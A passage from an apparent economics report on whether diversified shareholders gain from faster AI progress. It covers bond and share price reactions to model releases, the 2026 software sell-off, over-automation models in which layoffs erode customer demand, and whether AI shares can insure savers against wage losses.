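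The effect also changes the earlier estimates of the cost of delay, which used a fixed discount rate of 8%. Unlike a pause at a single lab, a delay across the whole industry would lower expected growth and probably interest rates, and lower rates would soften the fall in share prices.

Interest rates may matter less than the risk premium. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the outcome is so uncertain that the riskless interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the risk premium on shares rises by about three points. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, Maresca (2026) gets a more extreme result by modelling AI that automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the riskless rate falls almost to zero and the premium on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Shareholders would then discount future profits at more than 20% a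 year, despite low bond yields.

### What prices did when new models came out

The economists Andrews and Farboodi tested some of these ideas in the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked prices from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and compared the results with those for thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

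They also separated faster-than-expected progress from disappointments, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where users predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. They fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would give a result that extreme about 4% of the time. The other 13 releases had no statistically significant effect on yields.

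Share prices showed no such pattern, as neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia had a lasting price change around either group of releases. This is the most direct evidence on whether news of faster AI raises the value of the whole portfolio, and it shows no sign of a large gain.

The study could easily have missed a small gain. If the S&P 500 moves by about 1% on a typical day, chance alone moves it by nearly 8% over 60 trading days. Averaging across 17 releases reduces that noise to about 2%, though more remains when the 60-day windows overlap. A true gain of 1% per release would therefore be too small to detect, even though 17 such gains would add up to a lot of money.

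The fall in yields contradicts the prediction of Chow and his colleagues. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi used, the fall means each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. They find both numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. In Maresca's model, good news about AI moves wealth towards shareholders, while holders of safe bonds expect to consume less. Rich households may also save much of their AI gains and lend the money out, which would push interest rates down.

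Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would accept a lower yield on its debt. Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The type of model seems to matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains more widely, so more households expect to be richer. If so, open releases may benefit customers more than closed releases do, while benefiting the labs' shareholders less.

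Investors had already sorted winners from losers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do. A portfolio that bought the companies with the most exposed workforces and bet against those with the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after the release. The paper's March 2024 version put the return at 0.44% a day. The effect was stronger among companies with more data, and it was separate from any effect of AI on companies' products.

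This is good evidence that investors expected some companies to profit from using AI, but little evidence about the total gain, because the 5% is a difference between two groups. A universal owner holds both groups, so it would be richer if the exposed companies rose by 5% while the others stayed flat, but poorer if the exposed companies stayed flat while the others fell by 5%.

### The software sell-off of 2026

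For a while in early 2026, investors believed that AI would ruin many software companies. Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and then plug-ins for particular professions. In *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, Zahn (2026) reported that some investors saw the tool as a replacement for widely used business software. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18% in one day, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. Software companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion of market value over six trading days.

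Struta (2026) reported for S&P Global that by 6 February a broad index of North American software shares had fallen by more than 20% for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat. Gains elsewhere had offset the losses. An investor who owned only software companies had good reason to fear faster AI, but an index investor might not have noticed the losses.

Struta also described problems other than new AI tools: slowing sales growth, heavy use of shares to pay staff, and layoffs among customers that pay for software per employee. The fall therefore overstates how much value investors thought the new tools would destroy.

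The software part of the S&P 500 lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April 2026, but by 6 October it was up 5% for the year (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. Several vendors had formed partnerships with AI labs, and customers were buying AI features from companies they already used. One strategist expected AI coding to become a bigger threat to the sector in late 2027, when more data centres will be available.

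Cybersecurity companies did best, because their customers were spending heavily on security in response to AI. Much of that profit is a cost to other companies that a universal owner also holds. A bank that pays CrowdStrike more to keep out AI-driven attacks is no better off than it was before the attacks became common.

By contrast, the Philadelphia semiconductor index was up 87.5% for the year in early October. *美股AI风向变了* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, shows that by late November the software and chip companies in the S&P 500 were both slightly down for the year, with software a little ahead. The two chip indexes differ, but within ten months investors had changed their minds about both industries.

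### Gains that go to companies outside the index

When Anthropic's tools drove down software shares in February, Anthropic was still private. Index funds owned the companies whose customers it might take, but had only an indirect interest in Anthropic. Most of any profit it won from those companies would have belonged to its founders, employees and private backers.

Anthropic listed in November, but an index fund that buys the shares now pays for growth investors already expect. The fund will earn an ordinary return if Anthropic meets those expectations, but it can't recover what its software companies lost to Anthropic before the listing. OpenAI's gains are still outside the index, and some AI companies may never list, or may list only in countries the fund doesn't cover.

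Faster AI progress probably makes this worse. A software company with five years to adapt can rebuild its products around AI or buy the start-up that threatens it, but with only one year it's more likely to lose customers to a newcomer. Incumbents' data and customer relationships helped them recover in 2026, which suggests they can adapt given enough time.

### Does it pay to have AI sooner?

The best evidence that investors value speed is the post-election sell-off over data centres on 5 November 2026. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the seven largest technology companies lost about $1 trillion. If faster building only moved money between holdings, the index should have fallen much less.

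But a ban on data centres is an unusually costly kind of delay, because it can idle chips that companies have already ordered. Chip shares fell 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026), nearly three times as much as the market. The timing is also odd, because shares had soared the day before, when investors already knew who had won (Gioino, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, 2026). And the market fell far less in September, when AI executives called for slower development of the models themselves.

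By a rough calculation, AI's arrival adds much more to a portfolio's value than having it arrive a year sooner. Suppose AI eventually raises the profits of all listed companies by 30%, and the portfolio trades at 20 times profit. With a fixed discount rate, AI's arrival adds 30% to the portfolio's value. If AI comes a year sooner, the owner collects one more year of the extra profit. A year's profit is a twentieth of the portfolio's value, so the extra 30% is worth 1.5% of the portfolio. A month is worth about 0.13%. If competition passes so much of the gain to customers that profits rise by only 5%, a whole year is worth 0.25%.

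Even the 1.5% gain is easy to lose. It would disappear if the faster schedule permanently shifted profits equal to 1.5% of today's total from listed companies to unlisted newcomers. A rise in interest rates could also keep the gain out of today's share prices, though the owner would still collect the extra year's profit.

For a market-wide portfolio, getting AI a year sooner is probably worth between slightly less than zero and about 1.5%, before counting any risk of harm. An investor can reasonably expect AI to make them much richer and still have little financial reason to want it sooner.

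## Do diversified shareholders profit when AI replaces workers?

A company that replaces staff with AI keeps the saved wages, except for whatever competition forces it to pass on to customers. If companies across the economy do this, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls, and a universal owner collects more profit from nearly everything it holds. The saved wages come from outside the portfolio, whereas much of what an AI lab gains by taking business from a software vendor is a loss to another of the owner's holdings.

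Small shifts in the labour share matter a great deal to shareholders, because wages are several times larger than profits. In *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) put US after-tax corporate profits at 12.2% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5.8% in 2000. If another 1% of GDP, about $330 billion a year, moved from wages to profits, profits after the 21% federal corporate tax would rise by about $260 billion, or 6.5%. Economic growth of 1% raises profits by only 1% if workers and owners keep the same shares. The earlier estimate of the value of AI's arrival assumed a 30% rise in profits, which a shift of about 4.6% of GDP from wages to profits would produce without any growth.

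### Past share gains at workers' expense

Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, studied why the real value of US corporate equity per person rose by 7.2% a year between 1989 and 2017, to about seven times its initial level. In their estimated model, a shift of income to shareholders, mostly at workers' expense, accounted for 40% of the rise. Economic growth accounted for 25%, a fall in the extra return investors demand for bearing risk for 21%, and lower interest rates for 14%.

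A 2019 draft by Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald attributed 54% of the increase to the shift, and this higher figure also circulates. The share attributed to economic growth barely changed between the two versions, from 24% to 25%. The uncertainty is mostly about how much of the increase came from redistribution and how much from lower interest rates and investors' greater willingness to take risks.

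The study ends in 2017, before the current AI boom, and its method would produce much the same result whether income had shifted from workers to shareholders because of automation, offshoring, weaker unions or less competition. It is good evidence that a lasting fall in the labour share raises stock prices, but it doesn't show whether AI will cause such a fall.

### Jobs and profits in 2026

The US labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less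 than half of that income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

Workers' share of GDP can fall while their pay rises. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) described a productivity boom in which output was growing faster than wages.

AI is a plausible cause of some of this, but the evidence is thin. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that only 5.7% of companies had deeply adopted AI by 2025, up from 1% in 2022, and that two thirds of these were technology companies. Deep adopters were about 6% more profitable than companies that hadn't adopted AI, though this may be because profitable companies can more easily pay for it. Companies in the early stages of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters. The study also found no significant link between adoption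 and revenue per employee, which should rise if companies were making the same sales with fewer people.

Profits have also soared outside the industries that sell or use the most AI. Baker reported that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics, 292% in chemicals and 590% in fossil fuels. Language models are an unlikely cause of the increase for oil producers.

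Some companies have cut jobs and credited AI. Salesforce's chief executive confirmed 4,000 such layoffs, CNBC reported in 2025. Yet US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, close to its level six years earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *3 Things NCCI Is Watching in the Economy* (2026), a November review by an insurance-data organisation, reported that employment growth then rose from an average of 28,000 jobs a month to 137,000 over the latest three months it covered. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). So far, shareholders have had higher profits without a collapse in employment, so it is still unknown whether those profits would last through one.

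If the labour share falls in future, some of the income that shifts away from workers may also go to replacing equipment rather than to shareholders. Income that doesn't go to workers includes depreciation, which the data-centre boom will push up. Companies calculate profit after depreciation, so the rising profit share is better news for shareholders than the falling labour share.

### Workers are also customers

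Workers spend much of their pay at companies that the universal owner holds. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) models what happens when each company ignores this spending.

The model has N identical firms in one sector, each with L tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it for c, so the firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. (This s is unrelated to the internalised share in the owner's inequality.) Automating also requires reorganisation, which gets harder as the firm automates more. If the firm automates a fraction α of its tasks, reorganisation costs kα²/2 for each of its L tasks, where k measures how difficult reorganisation is.

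Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task therefore removes

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

of spending. All N firms share the sector's sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N, and its competitors lose the rest.

Write Π₀ for a firm's profit when nobody automates, and ᾱ for the average automation rate in the sector. Firm i earns

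π = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − kαᵢ²/2).

If the firm automates slightly more, the sector average rises by only 1/N as much. Its profit per task therefore changes at a rate of s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ. The firm stops when this reaches zero, so the competitive automation rate is

(s − ℓ/N)/k.

This formula doesn't include the other firms' choices, so a firm automates the same amount whether it expects its competitors to automate a little or a lot. Each firm would automate this much even if all of them understood that they were destroying their own customers' income.

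An owner of all N firms would change every firm's rate together, so the average would move one for one and the whole of ℓ would count. The cooperative rate, which maximises joint profit, is

(s − ℓ)/k,

and the gap between the two is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

The formulas apply when they give rates between 0 and 1. A monopolist has no gap, because it already bears the whole loss in sales. The gap is widest in industries with many small firms.

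In the paper's main numerical example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. If the wage is $100,000, AI saves $70,000 per task and removes $35,000 of spending in the sector. The table gives each firm 1,000 tasks and sets k equal to the wage, as in the paper's charts.

| | Tasks automated per firm | Yearly saving | Reorganisation cost | Lost sales | Change in profit |
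|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing firms | 700 | $49 million | $24.5 million | $24.5 million | 0 |
| One owner of all firms | 350 | $24.5 million | $6.1 million | $12.3 million | +$6.1 million |

Competing firms automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profit. With these numbers, they end up exactly as profitable as before they automated anything. The loss comes from the last few hundred tasks. A competing firm keeps automating until the next task costs $70,000 to reorganise. Automating that task adds nothing to the firm's own profit but takes $35,000 of sales from other firms. The common owner stops when the next task costs $35,000 to reorganise.

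The common owner still replaces 350 workers per firm, and those 350 workers together lose $24.5 million a year. The owner would automate nothing only if automating each task removed at least as much spending as it saved. For that to happen in this example, AI would have to cost at least $65,000 per task instead of $30,000. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, diversified shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want less automation than competition produces, but not to oppose automation altogether.

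### Partial concern for other companies

Real companies with overlapping shareholders probably fall between full competition and a single owner. Falk and Tsoukalas don't model that case, but their framework is easy to extend to it. The next formula is this report's extension.

Let each firm put a weight m on its rivals' profits. A weight of 0 means that it ignores them, and a weight of 1 means that it values a dollar of their profit as highly as its own. An automated task costs the firm itself ℓ/N and costs its N − 1 rivals ℓ/N each, so the demand loss the firm counts becomes

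ℓ[1 + m(N − 1)]/N.

Its automation rate is (s − this loss)/k. With many firms, the loss it counts is close to mℓ. In the example, a weight of 0.1 lowers automation from 700 tasks to 665 and raises each firm's profit by $1.2 million. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 525 tasks and raises profit by $4.6 million, three quarters of what a single owner could gain. The first cuts add the most profit per task because automating those tasks barely saved the firm more than it cost.

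A universal owner also has no shares in most small businesses. Falk and Tsoukalas show that if M of a sector's N firms maximise their combined profit, they count only M/N of the lost demand. If listed companies made up 40% of the sector and acted together, they would automate 560 tasks each, while unlisted firms would automate 700. The listed companies would bear the full cost of automating less, but 60% of the sales they preserved would go to firms outside the index.

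The model leaves out the incentives that determine whether fund managers would press companies to behave like this and whether executives would listen. Falk and Tsoukalas are pessimistic about voluntary agreements between firms, because each firm profits by breaking the agreement.

### Does the lost spending come back?

Shareholders spend some of their gains, though less than workers would. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. The richest 1% of Americans hold half of all corporate shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half hold 1.1%. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculated that an extra dollar of AI-related share wealth raises consumption by about 1.6 cents a year. If shares trade at 20 times profit, an extra dollar of yearly profit creates $20 of wealth and about 32 cents of yearly spending.

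Falk and Tsoukalas tested this kind of spending and found that when reorganisation is free, the problem disappears only if owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector, which is 50% in the example. When reorganisation is costly and there are many firms, owners' spending doesn't change either automation rate. It multiplies joint profit by the same factor at every rate, so the same rate is still best.

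Wages might also fall as AI displaces workers, which would slow automation. If the wage in the example dropped to $80,000, each automated task would save $50,000 and remove $28,000 of spending. Competing firms would then automate 500 tasks, against a joint optimum of 220. The gap narrows from 350 tasks to 280, but it is larger relative to the optimum. Falk and Tsoukalas found that falling wages can end over-automation only by bringing pay close to the cost of AI, and by then workers have little left to spend.

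AI might instead raise wages. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises workers' pay by making them more productive, but income from AI grows even faster, so the labour share of income falls. With the model's baseline numbers, 10% more AI lowers the labour share by about 1%, for example from 52.7% to 52.2%. Shareholders could then have both a larger share of the economy's income and richer customers.

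Falk and Tsoukalas allow for the possibility that η is above 1, in which case displaced workers end up with more income than before and competing firms automate too little. They think this is unlikely because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. But those studies followed the people who lost their jobs, whereas companies' sales depend on everyone's pay. Fortune (2026) quoted an investor's estimate that the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts after spreadsheets arrived. A bookkeeper who never worked again suffered a serious loss, but a supermarket chain's sales would hardly have changed if an analyst shopped there instead.

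Falling prices are another way for spending to recover. Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* replied to a popular scenario in which AI layoffs reduce spending and weak spending causes more layoffs, without limit. He argued that the scenario ignores prices, which fall when companies can produce more cheaply, leading people to buy more. Prices fall in Falk and Tsoukalas's model too, and they accept that this leaves customers better off than the dollar figures suggest. But workers in the model spend a fixed fraction of their income in the sector, so lower prices let them buy more goods without raising any firm's revenue. Albrecht's argument therefore gives more reason to expect output to hold up than profits.

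Investment and government spending also create demand. The model treats them as a fixed amount, although companies are now building data centres partly because they expect to automate. Finviz published the objection that AI profits become somebody's income, which people then spend or invest, and that the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates if demand weakens. If the rate cuts succeeded in sustaining demand, shareholders would gain the wage savings and keep most of the sales. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that output stays at its full potential throughout, so it cannot show whether layoffs would cause a recession.

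Over-automation gets worse if AI produces more output per task than a worker. Each firm then automates further in the hope of taking customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when every firm does it. When firms could enter the market freely, enough of them entered for over-automation to continue in more than 94% of the parameter combinations that Falk and Tsoukalas tried. They also argue that a model with several sectors would show a larger problem, because people who lose their jobs in one sector cut their spending in all the others.

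### What a universal owner would count differently

The common owner in the paper owns companies in only one sector. A universal owner also holds shares in companies that supply AI, so it recovers part of the $30,000 fee for each automated task. If those suppliers keep 40% of their revenue as profit, as in the earlier example of a gain moving through the portfolio, the owner recovers $12,000 per task, and its preferred number of automated tasks rises from 350 to 470. If an unlisted lab such as OpenAI collects the profit, the number stays closer to 350.

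Lost sales may also hurt the owner less than they do in the model. Firms in the model keep producing the same amount and sell it for less, so each dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit. A real restaurant with fewer customers buys less food and schedules fewer shifts, so its profit falls by less than its sales. If a dollar of lost sales cost companies only 30 cents of profit, each automated task would cost the owner $10,500 instead of $35,000. Counting the AI suppliers' profit, the owner would then want 715 tasks automated, slightly more than the 700 that competing firms choose.

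With these numbers, the owner prefers that companies replace workers only if each dollar of lost sales reduces profit by less than about 34 cents. The loss is probably larger in a sudden downturn, because companies can't quickly get out of rents, debts and staff contracts, and because the food supplier and the waiters also have less to spend. It should shrink over several years as companies adjust. A diversified investor therefore has more reason to fear a fast wave of layoffs than a slow one of the same size.

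Shareholders would benefit from a tax that restrains automation only if firms received the revenue. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the only remedy that fully closes the gap is a tax on each automated task equal to the demand loss that the firm imposes on others. With many firms, that is $35,000 in the example. Compared with untaxed competition, each firm gains the full $6.1 million if the government returns the revenue to firms as a lump sum, loses $6.1 million if the government keeps it, and neither gains nor loses if the government pays it to workers, who spend half of it in the sector.

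In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a universal basic income raises profits without changing how much firms automate. The newsletter Forward Future objected that the paper treats this income as a fixed sum and ignores its wider effects on the economy. It cited a study of Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. The objection is fair, and Falk and Tsoukalas limit their result to the simple payment they modelled. But the Alaska study measured employment, so it doesn't show whether a basic income would lead firms to automate less.

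### A trap that firms could leave together

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) accept that layoffs reduce demand but dispute that firms will always automate too much. They study local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI. A firm can keep a team of specialists, whose salaries it must pay however much business it has, or it can rely mainly on AI and pay for each use. A firm with a team delivers better work and needs less AI per dollar of sales, so it earns a wider margin. A team is therefore worth having only when the firm has enough business to cover the salaries.

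In an invented example, a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees and pays $2 million in salaries. An automated firm keeps 75 cents and pays $0.6 million. Each firm has $10 million in sales when most firms in the city keep their teams, and $9 million when most have automated.

| | Profit with a team | Profit after automating |
|---|---|---|
| Most firms keep their teams | $7.0 million | $6.9 million |
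| Most firms automate | $6.1 million | $6.15 million |

In either row, no firm gains by changing course alone, so both situations can last, though every firm earns more in the first. In Banerjee and Wang's model, expectations can determine which one occurs. Firms rebuild their teams if they expect local demand to recover, and automate if they expect it to shrink. Wage cuts don't remove the problem if the supply of workers responds strongly enough to pay. Local ownership doesn't remove it either, because AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms.

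Banerjee and Wang's model offers more to an investor with influence over many companies. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, restraint always costs the firm that practises it, so the investor would have to keep up the pressure indefinitely. In Banerjee and Wang's, firms need to coordinate only once, because afterwards each has its own reason to keep its team. Banerjee and Wang propose temporary payments from automated firms to firms with teams, which would cost the government nothing. However, a universal owner would benefit less than local shareholders, because it also owns companies that receive some of the AI fees leaving the city.

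Neither paper measures how often real industries fall into its trap. Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since cheaper production normally raises profits. In 2026 the United States had neither. They call their result a warning about a weakness in the economy, and note that demand losses may stay too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

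### How much depends on new jobs

In this model, whether displaced workers find new jobs matters more to shareholders than whether firms limit automation. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their income instead of 30%, each automated task would remove only $10,000 of spending. Competing firms would still automate 700 tasks, but each would gain $17.5 million a year instead of nothing. A single owner would automate 600 tasks and gain $18 million, so coordination would add only $0.5 million.

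The fraction recovered probably rises over time as people retrain and companies create new kinds of work. That makes the loss of demand mostly temporary, while a lower labour share can last for decades. Suppose AI permanently moves 1% of GDP from wages to profits, which raises profits by 6.5%, and weak spending cuts profits by 10% for three years. The three bad years would cost a portfolio priced at 20 times yearly profit about 1.5% of its value, while the permanent shift would add 6.5%.

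Slower automation could avoid some of that 1.5% loss, but it would also delay the higher profits. Each year of delay would cost 6.5% of a year's profit, or about 0.3% of the portfolio. An owner that cared only about share values would accept a delay of up to four years if it prevented the whole slump, but less than one year if it prevented only a fifth of it. Pension savers who lost their wages in the meantime would have reason to choose differently.

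## Do AI shares protect savers whose wages AI threatens?

Most people who save through a diversified portfolio also have wages to lose. A 45-year-old paralegal with an index fund could gain from AI as a shareholder but lose much more as an employee. Whether she comes out ahead depends on how much she owns compared with what she earns, and on whether the shares she can buy rise when her pay falls.

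### Who owns the shares

According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), US households in the wealthier half but outside the richest tenth held 11.6% of household-owned shares and mutual funds in early 2026, down from a peak of 21.2% in 2002. The poorer half held 1.1%, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.

That measure leaves out shares in retirement accounts, as Liverance (2026) explains in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*. Ordinary workers own a much larger portion of those shares. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), the worker owns an account whose value rises and falls with the market. The richest 1% hold 11.8% of these savings, the sum of the figures in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) and its companion series for the top 0.1%.

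Defined-benefit pensions are even less concentrated. The richest 1% hold 6.6% of them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements* (2026) and the matching series for the top 0.1%. But these plans promise a pension based on salary and years of service, so a teacher in one doesn't get a larger pension when Nvidia's share price doubles. The gain mostly goes to the employer, or to the taxpayers who would otherwise have topped up the fund. If the teacher loses her job to AI, she also stops earning pension rights. Many of the large public funds known as universal owners run such plans.

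In 2025, 56% of American families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Only 19% owned shares directly, and their median direct holding was $30,000, against an average of $524,300. In the 2022 survey, the median holding among shareholding families in the poorer half by income was $12,600 (Beren, 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*).

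How well AI shares protect savers also depends on their age. Rugaber (2026), in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, reports that share gains helped make families headed by someone aged 75 or over the wealthiest in the country, while the youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025. A retired couple can gain from an AI boom without risking any wages, whereas a 25-year-old has 40 years of pay at stake and usually owns few shares.

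### How many shares would make up for a pay cut?

Suppose AI reduces a household's pay from $80,000 to $60,000. The household breaks even if

shares owned × rise in share prices = value of the lost pay.

A wage cut of $20,000 a year costs $20,000 if it lasts one year and about $154,000 in today's money if it lasts ten, at a discount rate of 5%.

| Rise in share prices | Shares needed for a one-year cut | Shares needed for a ten-year cut |
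|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $308,000 | $2.4 million |
| 18% | $111,000 | $858,000 |
| 30% | $67,000 | $515,000 |

The first row uses the rise in profits from moving 1% of GDP from wages to profits, and the last uses the 30% rise assumed earlier for AI's eventual arrival. The middle row uses the growth in the value of American households' share portfolios during 2025, from Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

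A family with $12,600 in shares gains about $2,270 from an 18% rise, which replaces less than six weeks of the lost pay. If its shares doubled, the gain would replace about seven and a half months of that pay.

Even these sums overstate the protection shares give, because only the part of the rise that AI causes should count. The family would have had the rest anyway. Losing a job also reduces income more than a 25% pay cut does. A household that loses the full $80,000 for a year needs $444,000 in shares to make it up from an 18% rise. However, AI may make many of the things the household buys cheaper, which would also help people who own no shares.

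If $330 billion a year moved from wages to profits nationwide, shareholders would receive about $260 billion after corporate tax. With everyone's pay falling by the same percentage, a household would gain only if its fraction of all shares were at least 1.27 times its fraction of all wages. The poorer half of households earn far more than 1.1% of wages, so most of them would lose, even counting their retirement accounts, while a universal owner's portfolio would rise.

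### Why owning every company is incomplete insurance

The household could try to do better by buying shares that rise when AI takes its work. Economists studied this kind of protection before the current AI boom. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, in *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, published in 2012 as *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*, argued that innovation exposes existing workers and shareholders to "displacement risk" because new companies take profits from old ones and new skills make older workers' skills less valuable. The economy grows, but much of the gain goes to people who found or join the new companies.

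An older saver would like to trade some of what she owns today for a share of what those people later build. But many of them are still children, and their companies don't exist yet, so she has nobody to trade with. Even if she owns every listed company, she has no claim on the early growth of the companies that will replace them.

This makes a wave of innovation a systematic risk. Listed shares in growth companies, which are expensive because investors expect profits to rise, offer partial protection. They tend to do better than shares in old industrial firms when technology changes quickly, and savers who fear displacement will therefore accept a lower average return on them. Gârleanu and his co-authors used this to help explain the value premium, the tendency of cheap shares in established companies to earn more over time. They estimated the size of the risk from differences in consumption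 between generations and found support for their model.

### Chen's model of AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applied the idea to AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and preface, and AI agents wrote the body.

The model has a typical household, which sets the price of listed shares, and a group of AI owners, who hold private stakes that the household can't buy. Each year there is a probability p of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Two numbers describe what it does:

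- Total consumption rises by a fraction η. Chen sets η at 0.5, so the economy becomes 50% larger.
- The household keeps only a fraction φ of its previous share of consumption. Chen sets φ at 0.5, so its share halves.

The household's consumption is therefore multiplied by φ(1 + η) = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so it falls by a quarter even though the economy grows by half.

Companies do well. AI companies begin with 15% of all dividends, and the singularity gives them a fifth of what the other companies had, which brings them to 32%. If the household starts with 70% of consumption, as in a later part of the paper, the singularity has these effects:

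| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 100 | 150 |
| Household's consumption | 70 | 52.5 |
| AI owners' consumption | 30 | 97.5 |
| AI companies' dividends | 15 | 48 |
| Other companies' dividends | 85 | 102 |

AI dividends more than triple when the household becomes poorer. Chen sets the household's risk aversion, γ, at 4, so an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to the household after the singularity as before. Investors will therefore pay more for a share that pays out then, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though it loses them money in most years.

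The result is a higher price-dividend ratio, meaning the share price divided by the yearly dividend. The paper gives these values for different yearly chances of a singularity, and for different chances that a singularity causes human extinction:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
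| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

AI shares can insure a saver against unemployment, but a greater risk of extinction makes this insurance less valuable because nobody can collect after extinction. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year and no risk of causing extinction, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If one singularity in five causes extinction, they cost 1.7 times as much.

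Other shares also become more expensive as the singularity becomes more likely, because their dividends rise by 20% when it arrives. If the yearly chance goes from 0.1% to 1%, with no extinction risk, the whole market's value rises by about 54%. A universal owner that judged its members' interests by the value of their shares would conclude that they were much better off. But the typical household is worse off, because it now faces ten times the chance of losing a quarter of its consumption.

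Real prices are consistent with the model but support it only weakly. In October 2025, the stocks J.P. Morgan classes as AI traded at 31 times expected profit and the rest of the S&P 500 at about 19 times, a ratio of about 1.6. Investors would pay that premium if they simply expected AI companies' profits to grow faster. Chen's paper also compares the Nasdaq with the S&P 500 and acknowledges that the match is imperfect, partly because the S&P 500 contains so many AI companies.

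### What the insurance costs and pays

Chen assumes that the size of the household's loss is fixed, regardless of what the household owns. The model therefore gives a price for the insurance but doesn't show how much of the loss a household could cover. The same parameters give a rough estimate for a single household too small to affect the model's prices.

If a singularity has a 1% chance of occurring each year and carries no extinction risk, AI share prices rise to about 2.35 times their former level when the first one arrives. Dividends rise by more, because the price-dividend ratio falls once part of the expected growth has happened. Other shares rise by 20% and the whole market by 50%. To cover the ten-year pay cut described earlier, a household would need about $114,000 in AI shares, $309,000 in a market-wide fund or $772,000 in other shares. AI shares are the best hedge of the three,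 but a family that moved its whole $12,600 into them would still recover only about ten months of the lost pay.

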